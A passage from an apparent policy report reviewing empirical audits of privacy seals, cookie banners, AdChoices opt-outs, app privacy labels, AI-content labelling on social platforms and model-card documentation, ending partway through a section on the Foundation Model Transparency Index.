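Some people who mean to refuse cookies don't, because they misunderstand how banners work. In a study by Farronato and colleagues, 52.2% of participants thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance. After adjusting for these beliefs, the researchers estimated that about 30% of participants meant to refuse, twice the share who clicked "reject all". In a follow-up survey by Utz and colleagues, 28 of 94 people expected that declining cookies would keep them out of the website, which would be a good reason to accept.

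Ignorance probably matters more for AdChoices, since only 27% of participants in the Carnegie Mellon experiment expected the icon to lead to an opt-out page. People who install their own browser opt out at a higher rate, which is consistent with this, although they may also care more about privacy.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Farronato and colleagues showed half the participants a banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every 60 minutes, and found no significant difference between the two groups' choices. But people closed banners more often as the week went on, and one week is too short to represent the years of banners that Europeans have seen. Of the 61 people in Utz and colleagues' survey who had clicked the notice, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy.

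The evidence is strongest for obstruction. Two randomised experiments found that hiding the refuse button reduced refusals, and refusals rose in the supplier's logs when the button appeared. When Nouwens and colleagues asked 25 people why their answers did not match their ideal privacy settings, the most common reason they gave was the design of the pop-up.

The usage data for AdChoices can't show whether people don't opt out because they don't understand the icon or because the process is too hard, since everyone who opted out had to overcome both problems. An experiment could test this by giving one group of users a clear explanation of the icon, a second group a one-click opt-out inside the ad, and a third group both. If the explanation alone raised opt-outs, an education campaign of the kind the industry has run might be enough. If only the one-click opt-out did, the industry would have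 to change the tool.

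## Audits of privacy seals, ad icons and cookie banners

People who refuse tracking, or who trust a website because it has a seal, can rarely check whether the company keeps its promise. An outside auditor can partly check this by visiting many sites with a clean browser, recording what each one displays, and comparing that with what the site then does. The comparison is the harder part because it requires evidence of the site's conduct, such as the cookies it sets or the emails it sends.

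### Seals and the sites that carried them

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used website safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites with automated software. The software entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered on a separate virtual computer, scanned them for spyware, and checked the site for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, matched these ratings to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most visited websites.

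SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy (50 sites), compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to carry it, but about one in 264 untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with one in 591 trustworthy sites. The seal was a weak warning sign, since most certified sites were still trustworthy.

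Certified sites tend to be complex, and a site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a plain page. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant.

A bigger problem is that a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer adware. Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts, had TRUSTe's seal, and a single address given to it received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It added that Maxmoolah and another of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme, and that a third had been on its list by mistake.

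Edelman answered that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That is plausible, but it makes his result better evidence that the seal misled visitors than that members broke their privacy promises. He cites a smaller study that is more directly about privacy. Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection.

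The seal's quality seems to have declined as membership grew. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. TRUSTe also decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices or privacy statement.

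The Better Business Bureau's rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and the bureau evaluated them in detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Few websites wanted the stricter seal, and the bureau closed it to new applicants after issuing about 630 certificates.

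### Privacy codes for browsers

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002 so that browsers could judge websites for their users. A site could send a "compact policy" with each cookie, a string of short codes for what data it collected, why, and how long it kept them. Microsoft's Internet Explorer compared the string with the user's settings. By default, it rejected cookies from other companies, such as ad networks, if they came without a compact policy or with one that failed its criteria.

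Sites therefore had a strong reason to send a compact policy, but little reason to make it accurate. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) used software to check compact policies from 33,139 websites for codes that did not exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. It found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. If each domain counts only once, the figure falls to 24%, because some hosts repeated the same error across hundreds of sites. Of the 391 TRUSTe-certified sites that sent a compact policy, 134 had errors, which suggests that TRUSTe did not review the codes.

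Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but others look deliberate. Amazon's entire policy was the invented code "AMZN", and Facebook's had once been "HONK". The same invalid string appeared on 2,756 sites, and Microsoft's support website had recommended it as a way around a cookie-blocking problem.

Another 4,360 sites used a string published in a blog post as a way to get cookies past any privacy setting. The software passed the string because it contained no detectable errors. When Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand, they could not find a privacy policy on 15 of them, and the policies on the other 15 did not match the string. The true share of misleading policies was therefore probably well above 34%.

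Internet Explorer accepted about 98% of the faulty policies because it checked only for prohibited combinations of codes and ignored nonsense. Leon and colleagues expected sites to correct their errors if the browser started rejecting faulty policies, though possibly by replacing them with errors that were harder to detect. Machine-readable marks on AI content could have the same weakness if software checks whether a mark is present but not whether it is true.

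### AdChoices on the web's most popular sites

Two university teams audited AdChoices in 2011. One, at Carnegie Mellon, examined members of the Network Advertising Initiative, who had to follow both that group's rules and those of the Digital Advertising Alliance (Komanduri, Shay and colleagues, 2011, *AdChoices?*). The team visited the home page and three linked pages of each of the 100 most popular American websites, in March and again in the summer. It kept the pages where a member was tracking visitors and at least one ad was unrelated to the page's content.

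In March, 35% of 164 such pages had the icon or an equivalent link, compared with 50% of 155 pages in the summer. Many of the improvements came around a deadline of 29 August set by the Interactive Advertising Bureau. Much of the gain came from links at the bottom of the page, which three websites used in March and 17 in the summer. The rules allow this, but visitors may have to scroll a long way to find the link. Pages that put a notice beside one ad often left it off others.

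Only ads that used browsing history needed a notice, and the researchers could not tell which ads did. They relied on industry estimates that about 80% of ads used it. If the true share was much lower, some pages without a notice were following the rules.

At Stanford, Hernandez and colleagues counted ads instead of pages. In August 2011, they found 627 ads from outside networks on the home pages of the 500 most popular American sites. Only 62 of these ads (9.9%) had the icon, and 32 had the word "AdChoices". The researchers stressed that they were testing the industry's publicity rather than its compliance, since a link in a website's privacy policy could be enough to satisfy the rules. Industry members had claimed that the vast majority of outside ads were behavioural and that the largest companies had embraced the icon. With the icon on only a tenth of ads, the two claims could not both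 be true.

Komanduri and colleagues also read members' privacy policies and tested the opt-out pages. By the summer, all 74 members described how they used data and offered an opt-out, but two policies had dead opt-out links. Only 18 members said they followed the alliance's principles, although the principles require members to say so.

The opt-outs had several problems:

- In February, the alliance's page failed to set one company's cookie in each of the three browsers the team tried, and the company was not always the same.
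- Neither opt-out page worked in Apple's Safari with its default settings.
- Four members warned in their own policies that some earlier opt-outs might not have been saved or no longer worked.
- The initiative grew from 66 members in February to 74 in August, with some companies leaving and others joining. Someone who had opted out of every member six months earlier was not opted out of about a dozen of the current ones.

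Members also defined opt-outs differently, which the rules allowed. In their policies, 35 promised to stop tracking the user or to collect no data, while 27 promised only to stop showing targeted ads.

### What the industry's own monitors check

The university audits are 15 years old. The advertising industry publishes newer figures, but only for companies that have joined its schemes. Ad Standards, the Canadian advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reported in its *AdChoices Accountability Program 10th Annual Compliance Report (2024)* that 48 of the 63 companies it reviewed were fully compliant. Five of the other 15 fell short only because they had not returned a form.

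Reviewers check each participant's website for a notice that visitors can see without scrolling, read its privacy policy, test its opt-out tool and use cookie viewers to follow data collection. They cannot see what happens inside the company, so participants use the form to describe their own practices on tracking across devices, consent for sensitive information, data from children and data security. For mobile apps, Ad Standards also relies on companies to say where they send data, because app security makes this hard to observe from outside.

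The 76% compliance rate therefore combines inspection with self-reporting. Ad Standards does not audit new participants in the calendar year they join. Its report omits the names of the companies that failed and the number of ads across the web that carry the icon, which is what the Stanford team counted.

Complaints are another weak measure, because people who do not know what the icon offers are unlikely to complain that it failed. Ad Standards received 569 complaints in 2024, but only 19 were about targeted ads, and 16 of those came from people who had trouble opting out. In most of these cases, the tool had failed to opt the person out of every company, and Ad Standards advised them to try again. Total complaints fell to 346 in 2025, nine of them about targeted ads, according to the Digital Advertising Alliance of Canada's *AdChoices Accountability Program Reports Strong Compliance and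 Decline in Consumer Complaints*. The alliance's director took the decline as a sign that notice and choice were working.

In the United States, monitors publish decisions on individual companies. BBB National Programs, which runs the American accountability programme, announced one such decision in March 2026. Its routine monitoring had found that ads from Audiomob, a London company that places audio ads in mobile games, had a "Report Ad" link but no clear route to an explanation of targeting or an opt-out. According to *Privacy Watchdog Ensures Audiomob Adheres to Digital Advertising Privacy Best Practices* (2026), Audiomob responded by adding the "AdChoices" text beside its ads and rewriting parts of its privacy policy.

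Audiomob says it reaches 300 million users, so this correction may matter more than a new icon on one website. But one decision does not show how many other companies have the same fault. The NAI (2026) announced more than 70 privacy reviews of its members for 2025, but these also leave out companies that never joined.

### Cookie banners after a refusal

Cookie banners are easier to audit at scale because software can click the buttons and record which cookies appear. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built a crawler at ETH Zurich and sent it to 97,090 websites popular in 15 countries covered by EU or British privacy law. It crawled 85,443 of them, using German internet addresses.

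On each site, the crawler looked for a banner, clicked through its menus and used a language model trained on button texts to identify what each button did. On separate visits, it then accepted cookies, rejected them, closed the banner, saved the default settings or did nothing, as far as the banner allowed. After each choice, it opened several pages on the site, scrolled to the bottom and recorded the cookies. A second model sorted these cookies by purpose. The researchers counted a site as tracking only if the model found at least two analytics or advertising cookies, because a single one might be an error.

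Each figure in the table below is a share of the sites where that problem could occur.

| Problem | Sites where it could occur | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics or advertising cookies but no banner | 64,828 | 32.0% |
| Banner has an accept button but no reject button | 33,431 | 56.7% |
| Analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor clicks reject | 16,231 | 65.4% |
| Analytics or advertising cookies before the visitor clicks anything | 48,843 | 73.4% |
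| Analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor closes the banner | 4,974 | 77.5% |

The 65.4% covers only the 10,615 sites where the crawler found a reject button, about an eighth of all the sites it crawled. Many of the others offered no reject button.

The team checked the software by hand on 500 random sites. The software had flagged 54 of them for ignoring a refusal, and 49 of those flags were correct. It missed another 29 sites that ignored refusals, often because it had not found the banner or the button. If one flag in ten is wrong across the whole crawl, the 65.4% falls to about 59%, so the reject button would still fail on most of these sites. The missed cases could raise the figure.

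Popular sites were more likely to show a required cookie banner, but also more likely to track users who refused. Among the 1,000 most popular sites in each country, 24.4% of those that needed a banner lacked one, compared with 55.8% in the lowest popularity group. Yet 70.1% of the popular sites with a reject button set tracking cookies after a refusal, compared with 57.2% in the lowest group. An audit of the banners alone would have wrongly ranked the popular sites higher.

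Bouhoula and colleagues also explained why an earlier audit by Célestin Matte and colleagues had found ignored refusals on only 5% of sites. Matte's team studied sites using the advertising industry's consent framework, which stores each visitor's choice as a coded record, and checked whether the record showed a refusal. Bouhoula's team checked the cookies on sites using the same framework and found that 81.9% of those with a reject button still set tracking cookies. The two audits ran years apart, but most of the gap probably comes from what they measured, since a site can record a refusal correctly and keep tracking the visitor.

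### Changing one's mind

EU law also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, tested this on the 158 sites they could reach among the 200 most popular worldwide. A researcher searched each site by hand for a way to withdraw while software recorded the cookies. On 33 sites, people could accept immediately but needed at least two steps to find the withdrawal option. Some of these may also be among the 32 sites that sent people to a different place or medium to withdraw.

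Of the 120 sites where the team could compare cookies, 69 (57.5%) kept analytics or advertising cookies after consent was withdrawn. Some may have failed to delete old cookies rather than set new ones, but companies can still use the old ones to recognise the visitor.

The team also studied 281 sites that used common consent software, to see whether outside companies were told when a visitor withdrew consent. On 101 of these sites, outside companies learned that the visitor had consented but never learned that the visitor had withdrawn consent, so they could go on using the data in the belief that they had permission. The team could check the industry framework's record on 136 sites, and on 22 of them it still showed consent after the withdrawal.

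Other audits test whether advertisers act on the refusals they receive. Aziz and colleagues, cited by Kancherla and colleagues, examined the Californian counterpart of the industry's consent framework and found that websites did not honour opt-out signals. In *Opted Out, Yet Tracked*, Zengrui Liu, Umar Iqbal and Nitesh Saxena tested advertisers through the auctions in which they bid to show ads. Advertisers tend to bid differently for a browser whose history reveals an interest, so their bids can show whether they still use that history after an opt-out. The team found that many did, under both European and Californian rules. This test comes closer than a cookie count to what people care about, because it detects the use of data as well as the means of collecting it.

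### Privacy labels in app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each app, listing the kinds of data it collects. Apple does not routinely verify the answers before publishing them. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford, covered 1,759 iPhone apps and compared privacy labels with the apps' code and the data they sent when first opened. About a fifth of the apps were labelled as collecting no data, but roughly four in five of those contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code from a company that collects user data. An app may not use every library it contains, so a library's presence does not prove that the label was false, but most of these apps also contacted a known tracking company as soon as they opened.

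### What audits miss

Audits rarely reveal intent. Bouhoula and colleagues believe that sites ignore refusals out of a mixture of ignorance and malice, but a site owner who files an advertising tracker under "necessary" by mistake produces the same result as one who does it on purpose. The distinction matters because better default settings in consent software would help careless owners but not dishonest ones. P3P is unusual because some of the false statements, such as "AMZN", could hardly have been accidents.

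Audits based on browsers also miss server-side tracking. A website can collect a visitor's activity on its own server and pass it to an advertising company from there, so the browser never contacts that company or receives its cookie. Bouhoula and colleagues counted only cookies, so a site that tracked visitors in other ways could pass their test. If more companies move tracking to their servers, the measured rate of ignored refusals could fall while the tracking continues. Detecting this tracking would require access to company records, which outside researchers usually lack. For the same reason, Komanduri and colleagues left out the AdChoices rules on data security and sensitive data, which concern what companies do internally.

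Finally, most audits do not measure harm to users. Bouhoula and colleagues treated a site that counted visits with two analytics cookies the same as one that let dozens of advertisers build profiles. Of the audits here, Edelman's came closest to measuring what users experience, because SiteAdvisor counted the unwanted emails and software that a visitor would have received, but he did not measure how many people trusted those sites because of the seal.

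## Audits of AI labels on social media

An auditor of AI labels can generate a picture, post it and check whether the platform labels it. The auditor then knows the right answer in advance, whereas an auditor of cookie banners has to infer what a website did from the browser's cookies. This method tests a platform's software on files fresh from the generator, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI pictures already in people's feeds have a label. To measure that, researchers must collect real posts and judge which ones AI made, which gets harder as the pictures improve.

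### Posts with a known origin

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported its first upload test in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

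In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 21 September 2026, with more generators but fewer files. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so this gave 17 files. They posted these publicly from an empty account on each of four platforms and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

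| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%), videos only |

Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is too large to be chance, even with only 17 files. The mix of generators differed, but a change at Instagram probably explains more of the increase. In March it did not seem to read Content Credentials, the industry's signed metadata, and in September it labelled files from Google and OpenAI that carried them. The EU's labelling rules had begun to apply in August, so the improvement may be partly due to the law.

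These figures are close to a best case. Fifteen of the 17 files in September carried a machine-readable mark, and nobody had edited them, taken screenshots of them or tried to remove the marks.

### Deepfakes in real feeds

Rijsbosch and colleagues also measured labels on other people's posts. At the end of August 2026 they searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from new accounts. They used 15 keywords linked to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". They collected 150 posts per keyword on each platform, and 10,722 remained after they removed duplicates, posts with several pictures or videos, and posts from before late August 2023.

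From these they drew 500 at random, 125 per platform, with 100 from the risk keywords and 25 from the AI keywords. Three of the researchers judged the posts by eye, with at least two of them looking at each post. They decided whether someone had generated or manipulated the content and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. They took their definition from guidelines on the AI Act that the European Commission published in July 2026. A deepfake had to meet four conditions:

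- It shows people, objects, places, other living things or events.
- These exist or could plausibly exist, which rules out dragons.
- It closely resembles what it depicts, which the researchers took to mean that it looks like a genuine recording.
- It would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

The researchers applied these conditions as a viewer with little technical knowledge would after watching a video once at normal speed. They ignored watermarks and captions that disclosed the use of AI, because they wanted to measure disclosure. Their definition doesn't require a deepfake to show a real person or be meant to deceive, so a realistic clip of an invented street counts. When two researchers judged a post, they agreed on whether it was a deepfake 84% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion.

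The researchers found 177 posts with generated or manipulated content, including 75 deepfakes. Of the 400 posts from the risk keywords, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. They also found fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and fake segments inserted into longer compilation videos.

With 43 deepfakes, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 20% to 48%. Rates on the four platforms ranged from 20% to 50%, but each comes from roughly ten posts, so they are a poor basis for ranking the platforms.

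The researchers counted content as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. This could bias the 33% in either direction. Five posts that they could not identify as generated had a platform label, which suggests that platforms sometimes have information that a careful viewer cannot see. But people who set out to deceive viewers are the most likely to have removed the marks that identify content as generated.

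The audit also could not count fakes that platforms had removed before the search. EU law requires large platforms to log their moderation decisions in a public database, but its users cannot filter for labelling decisions on any of the four platforms. Instagram's entries since January 2025 show that it removed or demoted 99.97% of the items it logged as synthetic media. A platform that deletes its worst fakes may therefore be doing more about fakes than its labelling rate suggests.

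Rijsbosch and colleagues also found clear progress. All four platforms now let creators label their own posts, and all four add some labels automatically. In early 2024, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein found no platform labels on 120 Facebook pages that posted a lot of AI content, probably because Meta had not yet introduced them.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), an audit from June 2025, falls between the two. AI Forensics, a research group funded by foundations, examined the top search results for ordinary hashtags. As Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise it, about half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram had a label or an AI hashtag, and creators had added most of the labels. In the 2026 sample, 58% of all AI content had a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture, and creators had added only about 40%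 of the labels on Instagram and TikTok.

The direction of change is more certain than its size, because the audits searched for different words and counted different things as AI content. A fifth of the 2026 sample came from searches for AI keywords, where labels were much more common, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to tick a disclosure box.

### Generators that leave no mark

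Many generators put no mark in the file for platforms to find. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 AI image systems for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, before EU law required any marks. They took 40 from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They asked each system for a picture of "A PhD student" and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They inspected the images' metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could obtain, and read the systems' documentation and any public code.

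Only 19 of the 50 systems (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Metadata was the most common type, used by 12 systems, and eight used an invisible watermark. Nine systems put a visible mark in the picture, but five of those let users remove it, three of them for a fee. Only four systems (8%) had a visible mark that users could not remove.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their output, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Many of those 40 were apps built on a few widely used models, from companies such as Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. The model makers often had a watermark available, but the app makers did not use it. The researchers suggested building watermarks into the models themselves. App makers would then have to remove the mark to produce unmarked pictures, whereas now pictures are unmarked unless the app maker adds one.

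The 38% is a share of systems. The share of AI pictures that start out with a mark is probably higher, because ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their images and presumably produce far more of them than a small phone app does. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies keep secret. But the number of systems matters more to someone who wants to deceive, because they need only one that leaves no mark.

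### Marks that platforms miss or delete

Platforms also miss marks that are present. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news photographs, analysed Indicator's March results. According to IPTC, Meta AI wrote its mark in an ordinary photo metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of Content Credentials. Instagram seemed to read only the photo field, and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex version. That would explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67%, since each recognised the output of two of the three companies. IPTC recommended that AI tools write both kinds of mark.

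Labelling had similar gaps in the September test. The platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling AI, although both tools had written marks in the metadata. TikTok labelled the Gemini files but missed both OpenAI files, although both sets carried Content Credentials. Clever evasion does not seem to explain these failures, because the marks were intact and free public tools could detect them.

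Platforms can also look for AI content without relying on marks. Files from a tool called Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, yet YouTube labelled the Luma video. YouTube had introduced a detection system in May 2026, and labels were much more common on videos uploaded there from July onwards. Such systems can flag genuine footage by mistake, so YouTube lets creators remove a label based only on automated detection. A creator who posts a fake could presumably remove the label too.

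Platforms also delete marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, where the platforms allowed it, and found that most of the original metadata was gone. The surviving marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote a new mark into the files it had labelled.

An AI picture downloaded from X and uploaded to TikTok can lack a label even if the generator and the original creator both followed the rules.

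### Labels that viewers have to look for

Even when a platform adds a label, the label may appear where few people look. Instagram and YouTube show some labels on the post and others only in the post description, which takes one or two taps to open. The table shows what Rijsbosch and colleagues found across all 10,722 posts, alongside the platforms' rules for creators as of August 2026.

| Platform | Posts with an AI label, risk keywords only | Labels visible on the post | Labels added by creators | What creators must label |
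|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 60% | 42% | Realistic video and audio, but not images |
| TikTok | 11% | 100% | 37% | Realistic scenes or people |
| X | 1% | 100% | Unknown | Nothing |
| YouTube | 5% | 82% | Unknown | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered |

The second column cannot show which platform labels best, because nobody knows how much of each platform's content was made with AI. X's 1% could mean that few of its posts used AI or that X missed most of those that did.

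Instagram labelled 14 of the 17 test uploads, or 82%. If 60% of its labels are visible on the post, a person scrolling past would see a label on only about half of the AI posts (0.82 × 0.60 = 0.49). If one file in five had also lost its marks before reaching Instagram, and Instagram labelled none of those, the share would fall to about 39%.

The result is only a rough guide because the 82% and the 60% come from different samples. The 82% describes new files that the researchers posted themselves, while the 60% describes labels on other people's posts, including labels that creators added. Creators' labels appear on the post itself, so the labels that Instagram adds automatically may be harder to spot than the 60% suggests. The result can be checked against the upload test, where six of Instagram's 14 labels appear to have been only in the description. That leaves visible labels on eight of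 the 17 uploads, or 47%.

Some platforms detect AI content but do not tell viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop Content Credentials, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes kept the result for internal use. An outside test cannot distinguish this from a failure to read the metadata. The remedies differ, because a platform that already reads the metadata only has to display the result.

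### Creators who do not disclose

When a file has no readable mark, labeling depends mainly on the person posting, who often loses attention by disclosing. Instagram's rules do not require users to label realistic AI photographs. X does not require creators to label anything, although it bans some kinds of deceptive media.

AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 automated TikTok accounts that mostly posted AI content, in 20 languages, for a month in 2025. Together they published more than 43,000 posts, which had 4.5 billion views. No label or other disclosure appeared on 55% of the AI content, and TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38%. Only 10% of the accounts labelled consistently. These accounts are unusual because they existed to publish AI content in bulk, but they show how little creators may disclose when the platform leaves labelling to them.

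Political advertisers are easier to identify than anonymous accounts and have more to lose from a scandal, yet most of their AI ads had no disclosure either. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising on television and online, had found at least 164 American political ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September 2026 (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Of these ads, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and they accounted for 78% of the nearly $80 million spent. Spending therefore averaged about $550,000 per undisclosed ad, compared with about $350,000 per disclosed ad. By 11 October the project had counted 220 ads and $137 million in spending, and more than 70% of the ads still had no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

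The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher. The researchers found ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. The last method finds only ads with disclaimers, and all three can miss an ad that has convincing AI footage and no disclaimer.

However, the count does not distinguish between uses of AI. Some campaigns used it only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. By contrast, Rogelberg describes an ad by Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivers an invented monologue about God and gender. A missing disclaimer matters far more in an ad like Paxton's, but the Wesleyan figures do not show how many of the undisclosed ads were of each kind.

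Laws did not solve the problem. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, and most of these laws required disclaimers. New York requires disclosure. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad there for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, that shows AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, strolling through a park and having a conversation that makes them look bad. Small text throughout the video states that Blakeman's campaign paid for it, but nothing in it mentions AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August about Blakeman's use of AI in his ads.

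## Audits of model documentation

AI labels are meant for anyone who scrolls past a post. Model documentation can protect the public only indirectly, such as when an engineer rejects an unsuitable model after reading its card, a corporate buyer asks about a gap, or a regulator or journalist catches a false statement.

An audit of model documentation can test its completeness, accuracy or consequences. A document is complete if it covers the subjects it should, it is accurate if its statements are true and support its conclusions, and it has consequences if somebody acts differently because of it. Suppose a model card reports that a model gives wrong medical advice in 2% of cases. To check completeness, an auditor only has to see that the figure is there. To check accuracy, the auditor has to rerun the test or examine its design. The figure has a consequence if a hospital with a limit of 1%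 chooses another model because of it. Completeness is the easiest to measure because the auditor needs only the document, and the largest studies measure little else.

### What the documents were meant to contain

Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wanted people to be able to compare models on fairness and suitability as well as on the usual performance scores. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), performance measures, test data, training data, detailed results, ethical concerns, and warnings or advice. The detailed results show the model's performance for each factor.

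An average can hide a serious weakness. If a face-reading model is right for 95% of 900 people in one group and 75% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is 93%, and only a breakdown by group shows that it is wrong for a quarter of the smaller group. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the two worked examples in the model card proposal, one card for a model that detects smiles and the other for a model that detects toxic comments.

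Datasheets do a similar job for the data used to train or test a model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses. A datasheet records why someone made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions a datasheet should answer, including who paid for the dataset, whether it identifies groups by race or gender, and whether the information came from the people it describes or from third parties.

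Both proposals were mainly for people who build or choose AI systems, though their designers also hoped to help policymakers. Datasheets could also help people whose information is in a dataset. The 2024 review of model cards reports a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. For instance, someone turned down for a loan may not know which model assessed the application, so they could not look up its card.

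### Model cards on Hugging Face

Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied model cards on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Of the 74,970 model repositories they counted, 32,111 (43%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so models with a card averaged about 13 times as many downloads as models without one.

Many of the cards had large gaps. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The gaps are in the sections that take extra work or give people a reason not to download the model. A developer who has just trained a model already has the training details, but has to run new tests to find out where it fails. This fits the prediction that disclosure is rarest where it most burdens or harms the discloser.

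A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), had partly different results. It examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics, model architecture and computing requirements. Only about 20% discussed interpretability (how far people can explain the model's outputs), and about 60% described uses the model was not meant for. The difference over evaluation may come from the choice of models, since 100 hand-picked cards are unlikely to resemble 32,000, most of which describe little-used models. The studies may also have counted different things, because naming a metric is easier than reporting results on it.

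Models with cards are downloaded more, but this does not show that cards attract users, because developers of popular models have more reason to write one. To test the effect, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and found that downloads rose moderately. This is one of the few tests of whether model documentation has any effect, and it suggests that people choosing models notice cards. But download counts don't measure whether anyone read the limitations section or picked a more suitable model because of it. The result also gives developers a reason to write good cards, since they can bring in more users.

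Neither study checked whether the cards were true. A developer could fill in every section with invented results and still get full marks for completeness. Similarly, under P3P, many websites sent browsers privacy codes that were well-formed but false.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Large AI companies publish much longer documents than most developers on Hugging Face, and they choose what to include. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares these companies using the same list of 100 questions, called indicators. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The indicators cover the resources that go into a company's flagship model, the model itself, and what happens after its release.

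*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 transparency indicators, worth one point each. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing the computing power used in the final training run, and another for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good enough answer. Before publishing, the researchers discuss the scores with the companies, which can point to information the team missed.

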